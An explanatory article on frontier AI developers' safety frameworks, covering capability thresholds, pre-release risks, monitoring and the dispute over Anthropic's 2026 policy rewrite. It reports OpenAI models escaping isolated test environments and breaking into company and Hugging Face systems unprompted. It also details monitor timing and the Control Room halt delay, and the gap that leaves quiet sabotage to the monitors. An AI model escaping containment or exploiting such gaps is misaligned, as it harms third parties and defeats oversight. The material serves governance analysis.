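# Safety frameworks for training frontier AI: what developers commit to, the evidence behind it, and how outsiders check it

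## What a safety framework is and when it applies

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will handle the most severe risks from its models: what it will test for, which results will trigger action, and what action will follow. The risks in question are on the scale of a pandemic that someone started with a model's help, or a cyberattack that cuts off power to millions of people. Companies mostly deal with lesser harms, such as biased or false answers, in other policies. The document has a different name at each company. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones in existence at a given time.)

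Several of the dangers that a safety framework addresses arise before a model goes on sale, while the developer is still training it or only the developer's own staff are using it. A framework that took effect only at the point of sale, as a car's safety certificate does, would start too late to address them.

### From pretraining to release

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the function, and software adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model contains a lot of information about chemistry, programming and the other subjects people write about, but it mostly continues the text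 it is given, which makes it a poor assistant. From this point on, the model also exists as a file. If it has a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, the file takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary consumer disk.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks (fixing a bug, proving a theorem, operating a computer), a program or another model scores each result, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involve tools, so a model in training may write and run code, open files or send requests over a network, at a volume no human could read. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review, improvements now come increasingly from post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, and reinforcement learning is a large part of that. A model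 can therefore gain a dangerous ability late in training, and a reassuring test result from the start of a run may be out of date by the end.

Developers evaluate the model throughout this process. Staff save copies of it at intervals (checkpoints) and test what it can do and how it tends to behave. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before any public release. Staff may use a version with fewer restrictions than customers will ever see. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by selling access while keeping the weights on its own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

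OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's safeguards by stage: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. Developers combine several safeguards because any one of them may fail.

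### What can go wrong before release

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for early safeguards in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, which makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, and it can do so from the developer's servers before it is released.

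Theft is the simplest route to harm before release. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the developer's monitoring. METR pointed out that a developer can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Security therefore has to be in place before the model becomes worth stealing, and a check at release comes too late. An employee could also misuse a model before any customer has used it.

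The model may also do damage itself, through the tools it has during training and testing. OpenAI described a 2026 case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

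The danger from faster AI research is less direct. Each more capable model arrives sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasons that this acceleration alone could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. A model that does much of the research also helps train its successor and produce the evidence about that successor's safety, and Anthropic treats both as opportunities for sabotage.

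METR considers tests before release necessary, but it also asked developers to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast what the next model will be able to do. Some frameworks already include requirements that apply during development. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that the company rates High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a model at the next level, Critical, needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI went further in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

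### The if-then rule

Under most frameworks, the developer names a severe harm, works out what ability a model would need to enable it, tests for that ability, and requires certain safeguards if the model has it. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. A cautious developer also treats the threshold as crossed when staff cannot show that the model falls short of it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve published frameworks contain capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not.

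METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an early example involving biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help and that no one could steal the weights. A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that could not prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved. Because each safeguard blocks a particular route to harm, the same test result can stop internal use at one company and further training at another, depending on which safeguard is missing.

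Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, worries that a model could help a small criminal gang shut down a city's water supply. Its analysts conclude that a shortage of people who can break into industrial control systems holds such gangs back today, so Larkfield decides to test whether a model can do that work without an expert. It builds 40 simulated water utilities for the test. Under its framework, if a model can take control of 10 or more of them unaided, or if staff cannot rule out that it soon will, Larkfield may continue training only with the model cut off from the internet and the weights under tight security. It may not release the model until a filter reliably blocks requests for this kind of attack.

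Halfway through a reinforcement learning run, staff test a checkpoint. Given one attempt at each utility, the model takes control of 4. A real attacker would keep trying, so the testers supply better hacking tools and allow 20 attempts, and the model takes control of 9. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. The result is still below the threshold of ten, but the previous checkpoint managed only 5 under the same conditions, and the run has weeks to go. The safety team cannot rule out a crossing, so it treats the threshold as met and checks the safeguards. The model has no internet connection, which is adequate, but 300 employees can still copy the weights. The chief executive pauses the run, cuts that number to 12, and hires an outside team to attempt a theft. The attempt fails, and training restarts 16 days after the pause. Release stays blocked because nobody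 has finished the filter.

If the testers had stopped after the first result, Larkfield would have continued training, believing it was doing nothing wrong, while 300 people were able to steal the model. The decision depended far more on elicitation and the clause about ruling things out than on the number 10. That number was also a judgement, as was the assumption that a simulated utility resembles a real one.

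In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because of that evidence and the earlier Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had rated that high, and that stronger safeguards were required.

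The rule is appealing partly because people who disagree about AI risk can all accept it. Those who expect catastrophe get a promise that work will stop when the warning signs appear, and those who find the fears overblown get a promise that it will continue until then. METR made this argument in 2023 but said it depends on accurate evaluations. It warned that the science of such evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the early signs without constantly raising false alarms.

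### How the frameworks came about

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September that year. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its promise to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI published its first framework that December (OpenAI, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a common set of commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and assess risks before release and "as appropriate, before and during training". In the extreme, it would not develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Four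 more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on the list ten months after the deadline.

Legislators have since made part of this practice a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. According to the research institute GovAI (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act also built on the companies' documents. As a result, a company may now have two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate framework to address its legal obligations and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

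While the law was becoming stricter, Anthropic narrowed its voluntary commitment. Until February 2026, it had committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. METR anticipated this problem in 2023 and proposed an exception that would let a developer continue if it openly told its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

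### Promise, evidence and outside checks

People arguing over whether a company "follows its framework" tend to conflate three questions: what the company promised, whether its evidence supports its judgement, and whether anyone else can verify either.

Working out what a developer has promised requires reading the exact wording. Larkfield promised to tighten security if it could not rule out a crossing, which binds it more than a promise to "consider" doing so. Anthropic's current policy says the goals in its safety roadmap are public targets against which the company will grade itself, not hard commitments. Policies also change, so a fair critic has to compare an action with the text in force on the day. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions by July 2026, five of them from that year.

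A company can keep its promise and still misjudge the danger. If Larkfield's framework had required only "a test" at the halfway point, a test with one attempt per utility and a score of 4 would have met the requirement, but the evidence would still have been too weak to support the decision to continue. Conversely, a company that runs a sound test a week late has broken its promise, but perhaps without putting anyone at risk.

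Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, especially confidence that comes from someone other than the company making it. A reader who learns from Larkfield's website that its model "remained below the threshold" cannot tell how many attempts the testers allowed. An outsider would need the test records to find out, and probably a conversation with the staff who produced them. Anthropic provides for two outside checks. External reviewers assess the reasoning in its risk reports (its periodic written assessments of severe risk) and may publish their disagreements. Roughly once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy limits this second review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result would not show that Anthropic's models are safe. The Seoul signatories committed to even less. They agreed to explain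 how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company could meet that commitment by saying that none do.

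## What the published frameworks require before release

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their rules for unreleased models in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and committed to publishing regular reports on risk. OpenAI kept the levels in its framework unchanged but used posts on its website to announce much stricter operating rules for training. Each company's obligations during a training run depend less on its headline promise than on the clauses that set timing, scope and who can withhold approval.

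### Anthropic's old rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. This commitment was central to Anthropic's policy until February 2026.

A ban like that only works if the company tests often enough to notice when it applies. From October 2024, Anthropic's schedule required staff to run a full round of tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. (Effective compute measures the size of a training run, counting better algorithms as well as more chips.) Each time, staff had to argue that the model was still far enough from every threshold.

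Anthropic originally set the interval at three months. On its page of policy updates, it reported that one round of tests in its first year under the policy had finished three days late, and it lengthened the interval so that staff would not rush. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This flaw, the same one that nearly misled the fictional Larkfield, matters much more than the three-day delay.

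Anthropic loosened other details. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold margin between the models it tested and a dangerous one, but Anthropic dropped the number because the science of evaluation could not support that much precision. In May 2025, it decided that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind involves many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) is more likely than theft to cause that. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but the change also excused Anthropic from defending a valuable model against the employees best placed to steal it.

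### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the ban. Version 3.4, in force since July, has a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

The two columns differ little for the least demanding threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation as well.

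Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own commitments differ at the next threshold, where a model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. A team with a few million dollars could then cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a well-funded team would gain little from using or stealing it. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 4 is meant to withstand most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as today's, applied to more kinds of use, and policy proposals for detecting such threats early, but it does not promise level 4 security.

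Anthropic's plan for itself differs most from the industry-wide recommendations at the threshold for automated AI research. The recommendations call for controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of how its models tend to behave, but the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced."

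Anthropic does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. An internal model qualifies if it does large-scale research with full autonomy, or if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

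The 30 days start when the company makes its own determination, and staff can keep using the model in the meantime. Anthropic must later explain how it decided to put the model into internal use and whether that decision still looks reasonable, so much of the public explanation comes after staff have started using the model. A model that is still in training and that staff have not put to use needs no report. A jump in biological ability alone does not require a report on an internal model, because the criteria for internal models cover only misalignment and automated research, but it does count for a public release. The fourfold trigger has been removed, so no published rule now requires a test at a given point in a training run.

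A report also restricts what Anthropic does afterward. Suppose Anthropic reports that two people must approve any copying of the weights, and a team later needs to suspend that rule for a month. Anthropic must either keep the rule or record the deviation, generally in the next report. For lasting changes, Anthropic says it should try hard to avoid significantly raising the risk. This is weaker than a ban, but it covers everything the report describes, including safeguards that no earlier version of the policy mentioned.

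The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

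Anthropic's policy requires it to pause development in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In April, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

### OpenAI's framework and its new rules for training

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

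OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during training only for risks rated Critical, not for those rated High. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) and the outlet's related coverage, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity but High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI must therefore contain the cyber risk while it develops the model, but it has no matching duty for the other two risks until deployment, even though faster AI research is mainly a danger inside the company.

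Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had acknowledged its framework, which mostly dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. In August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. By mid-November it had published two sets of operating rules but was still rating models on the old levels.

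The August rules dealt mainly with monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored only some of its training runs, but the rules made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models, uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word fragment) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Where it applies, monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of inference (running a model to produce output). Constantin called that "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because much of a developer's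 computing goes to other work.

In November, OpenAI described a fuller system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The most detailed account is a Japanese newspaper article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under OpenAI's system, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before release.

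OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it also isolates the models. Frontier models train without live internet access. Each task runs in a restricted software environment inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer kept separate from the physical one it runs on), and another barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. It monitors all output from frontier research models, and if a model reaches the internet, software alerts security staff and pauses the job.

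One argument for such strictness is that a model in research hasn't finished its safety training. Another is that the work can run at an unusual scale, where no human reads every action. In one project, OpenAI set 10,000 copies of a model to work together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop jobs quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job that runs a model, and able to halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button. The delay exists because the infrastructure stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room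 fails, frontier research models stop producing output.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the instruction to pause. Under the August timetable, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. The automatic pause removes most of that delay when a model reaches the internet. It would not help if a model stayed inside the barriers and quietly sabotaged an experiment, because stopping that depends on the monitors detecting it.

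A model that passes the first review is no longer isolated. Employees may use it with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The review between research and internal deployment is therefore the most important one before release. OpenAI tests whether the model tries to evade security restrictions, and replays records of real work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the model would have behaved. It also tests whether monitors could catch the model misbehaving, which is easier when the model writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. Once employees have the model, OpenAI applies the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse as it does for the public, and watches especially for confidential data leaving the company.

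OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, and EconoTimes reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. So the rules for research now apply well below the Critical level. But they describe OpenAI's current practice in a post that it can replace with another, while the Preparedness Framework, with its two levels, remains the formal policy. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to turn its guidelines for safety documentation into rules.

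| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (framework plus 2026 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | The reporting schedule, or an internal model with much greater misalignment or research risks | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release |
| How often | Every 3 to 6 months; within 30 days for such an internal model | At each move, with continuous monitoring in between |
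| What happens at a threshold | Planned protections, and a public account of whether they meet the industry recommendations | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Must training stop? | Optional, except in two scenarios involving competitors | Implied at Critical if safeguards are inadequate; automatic for a job that reaches the internet |

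OpenAI covers its legal obligations in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models that cross the computing thresholds set in law. Its Preparedness Framework has no such threshold and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles California's Senate Bill 53 separately. A company could therefore break its best-known safety promise without necessarily violating the document that a regulator would hold it to.

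### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

All three companies had capability thresholds in the policies that METR compared in 2025, but they attached different consequences to them.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework provides for a review of the written safety argument before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For the levels that concern AI research, the framework extended the review to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI later put its first check at roughly the same stage.

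Meta's February 2025 framework had the most explicit commitment to stopping development. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. At the next lower risk level, where a model would significantly help with such an attack, Meta would withhold release but could continue development.

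METR singled out xAI and the smaller developer Magic for relying heavily on benchmark scores. Under its August 2025 policy, xAI aimed to deploy only models that answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information. An outsider with access to the test could check that number, unlike a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". But the test measures how well a model refuses, and an employee or someone who steals the model can remove its refusals. The threshold also applies at deployment, which is too late for most of the risks that arise in training.

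These are all 2025 texts, and companies revise their frameworks often, so the current requirements may be different.

### What happens when competitors do less

Suppose a competitor of Larkfield releases a model that has no filter and can take control of 20 of the simulated water utilities. Any gang that wants to attack a water supply can now use that model. Keeping Larkfield's weaker model off the market protects almost nobody, and Larkfield loses its customers. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis, in which a developer argues that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other models already pose.

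Several frameworks let a developer's safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. In the current version of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 version. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that it might adopt them only if others did too. Anthropic's separation of its plans from its recommendations a year later was therefore less new than the reaction to it suggested.

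The argument's obvious weakness is that every company can make it at once. If Larkfield relaxes its rules because of the competitor, a third company can relax its own because of Larkfield, and each step looks small. The argument also works much better for misuse after release than for dangers before it. If Larkfield's own model breaks out of its test environment and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital is no safer because a worse product exists elsewhere.

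If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute level of risk, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This makes it harder to proceed than in the ordinary case, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only have to inform them.

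An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to slow down. The obligations apply only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but it need not delay.

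This list does not include a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation prompted the clauses, yet Anthropic has made no commitment to pause in it. Anthropic also treats uncertainty in the opposite way from a cautious if-then rule. Larkfield tightened its safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has good evidence about its competitors, whose models and security it cannot inspect. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which scenario applies.

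### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was the danger of pausing alone, which was also the reason for these clauses. It said it had not yet faced that situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic had also come to find the earlier versions too rigid, because they listed the controls that each future level of ability would require. It could not say years ahead which tests or safeguards would be right, so the recommendations now ask for a strong argument that the risk is low, without prescribing a method.

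An Anthropic assessment earlier that month gave this some support. On 10 February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a personal account by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the original idea. One aim was to create forcing functions. If a company states in its policy that it is unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, it has a strong reason to build those protections in time. If it can't, it must either stop training or change the policy, and the pressure to change the policy is greatest when the rule is about to set the company back.

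Anthropic now wants the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to create the same pressure. By 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, it announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching the projects is a modest achievement compared with having the security they are meant to deliver. To its credit, Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

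Critics accused the company of breaking a promise that people had relied on. The promise to hold back had distinguished the policy from an ordinary statement of good intentions. An employee might have taken a job because of it, or a legislator might have worried less about the company. To people like these, a promise that lapses when competition gets fierce was never worth much, because that is when a company would be tempted to cut corners.

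Anthropic always called the policy a living document, which justifies changes to tests and intervals but is a poor defence of this change. When Anthropic introduced more flexible rules in October 2024, it said it was doing so "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It had presented the ban as fixed, even as the details changed.

A better reply is that the ban had an exception all along. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anyone who read the whole document therefore had some warning. But the footnote covered a particular emergency, and Anthropic rewrote the general rule in 2026, before that emergency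 had arrived. It could have kept the ban and spelled out the exception more fully, much as METR had proposed in 2023.

The most persuasive defence of withdrawing the promise is that doing so was more honest. GovAI judged it better, on balance, for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. If Anthropic's leaders already knew they would not stop alone, the old text was misleading people, and withdrawing it helped them. But this defence justifies disclosing the decision more than making it, and it is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it implies that the promise had been unreliable for some time before February.

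It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the rule than that it broke it, because it made the change openly, two weeks after concluding that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for AI research. The practical loss to the employee or the legislator is much the same either way. They have gained regular risk reports, which GovAI considers valuable for transparency, although it notes that the reports and the roadmap still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

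GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI, at least, had made its training rules much stricter by November, though it had a pressing reason to do so because its own models had carried out a break-in.

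## How the thresholds were chosen: threat models, expert judgement and calculation

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, work on a model that crosses the Critical threshold should halt until the company has specified safeguards good enough for that level. A threshold that is too low therefore stops useful work needlessly, but raising it too far lets a dangerous model through. Developers have mostly set thresholds by imagining a disaster and working out what a model would have to do to cause it, and they have published very few calculations.

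### From a disaster to a test

Analysts call this chain of reasoning a threat model. OpenAI starts with the size of the harm. Under its framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI sets thresholds for a type of risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm. OpenAI must have, or be able to build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also take effect at once or be impossible to repair. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

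The requirement for a test can exclude a risk because nobody knows how to measure the ability, however bad the outcome would be. OpenAI keeps a second list of areas that need more research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, or to undermine its safeguards. These are among the main ways a developer could lose control of a model, but none has a High or Critical threshold of its own. OpenAI dropped persuasion altogether. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles it through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning.

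To illustrate the rest of the chain with biology, suppose the disaster is an epidemic that a small group starts on purpose with a known pathogen. Analysts split the attack into stages, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists as ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The analysts then ask at which stage such groups usually fail. They might settle on the laboratory work, because much of that skill is never written down and beginners can't tell why an experiment failed. In that case, a model would be most dangerous if it could patiently tutor beginners and diagnose their failed experiments.

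Developers then turn that conclusion into a description of a model's ability. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives "novices", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Staff then need a test to stand in for the ability, such as questions about experiments that went wrong. If the analysts chose the wrong stage, and most groups fail because their members quarrel or get arrested, a model could score very well on the test without changing the risk much.

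OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This fixed baseline is useful because if staff compared each new model with the best one already on sale, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model giving "meaningful" help. Koessler and colleagues had pointed out the year before that it was often unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems.

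OpenAI states most of its thresholds in words, but its Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a number. A model reaches that level if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if it causes a leap like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI does not explain in the framework why it chose a fifth. Anthropic set its own threshold for research speed at a factor of two, measured against a different baseline. Both companies fear that research will move too fast for humans to oversee, but neither has shown what speed would be too fast.

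### Computing power, ability and risk

The simplest alternative to basing a threshold on a model's abilities is to base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements at 10²⁶. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test.

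Compute is a poor guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that better data and model designs raise a model's abilities without extra compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that training had taken less than 10²⁶ operations, and often far less, for most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed some of the most capable models. Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

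A risk threshold, at the other extreme, sets the highest tolerable probability of a given harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

A risk threshold is useful because it refers directly to what people care about and lets a company compare different kinds of danger. Without a common unit, Larkfield might spend heavily to prevent a biological attack while tolerating a cyberattack that is ten times as likely to kill the same number of people. And if the company fixes the tolerable level in advance, it can't decide after seeing an alarming estimate that the risk was acceptable all along.

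The risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on models of what might happen and on expert opinion. The information they need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to use them. A strict limit gives a company a reason to bias its estimates downward, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Koessler and colleagues suggested having separate experts estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person could control the overall estimate.

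Even a perfect estimate of risk would not settle how much risk to accept, and other industries have not agreed on a level. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

They therefore recommended a compromise in which a company uses a risk threshold to help set its capability thresholds, then bases daily decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will harm. At the time, companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to catastrophe and to pay little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it.

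### Working through the numbers

The basic calculation is short. Multiply the number of attempts per year by the increase in the chance of success that the model provides, and multiply the result by the harm a successful attempt would do:

extra harm per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here N is the number of attempts, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without the model, and D is the number of deaths if an attempt succeeds.

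Suppose Larkfield's analysts apply this to groups that try to start an epidemic (all the figures here are invented). They guess that two groups a year make a serious attempt, that each has a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with it, and that a success would kill 10,000 people. The model then adds 2 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 400 expected deaths a year. The analysts also record a plausible range for each input.

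| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Extra deaths a year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 100 to 1,600 |
| Increase in chance of success | 0.5 points | 2 points | 5 points | 100 to 1,000 |
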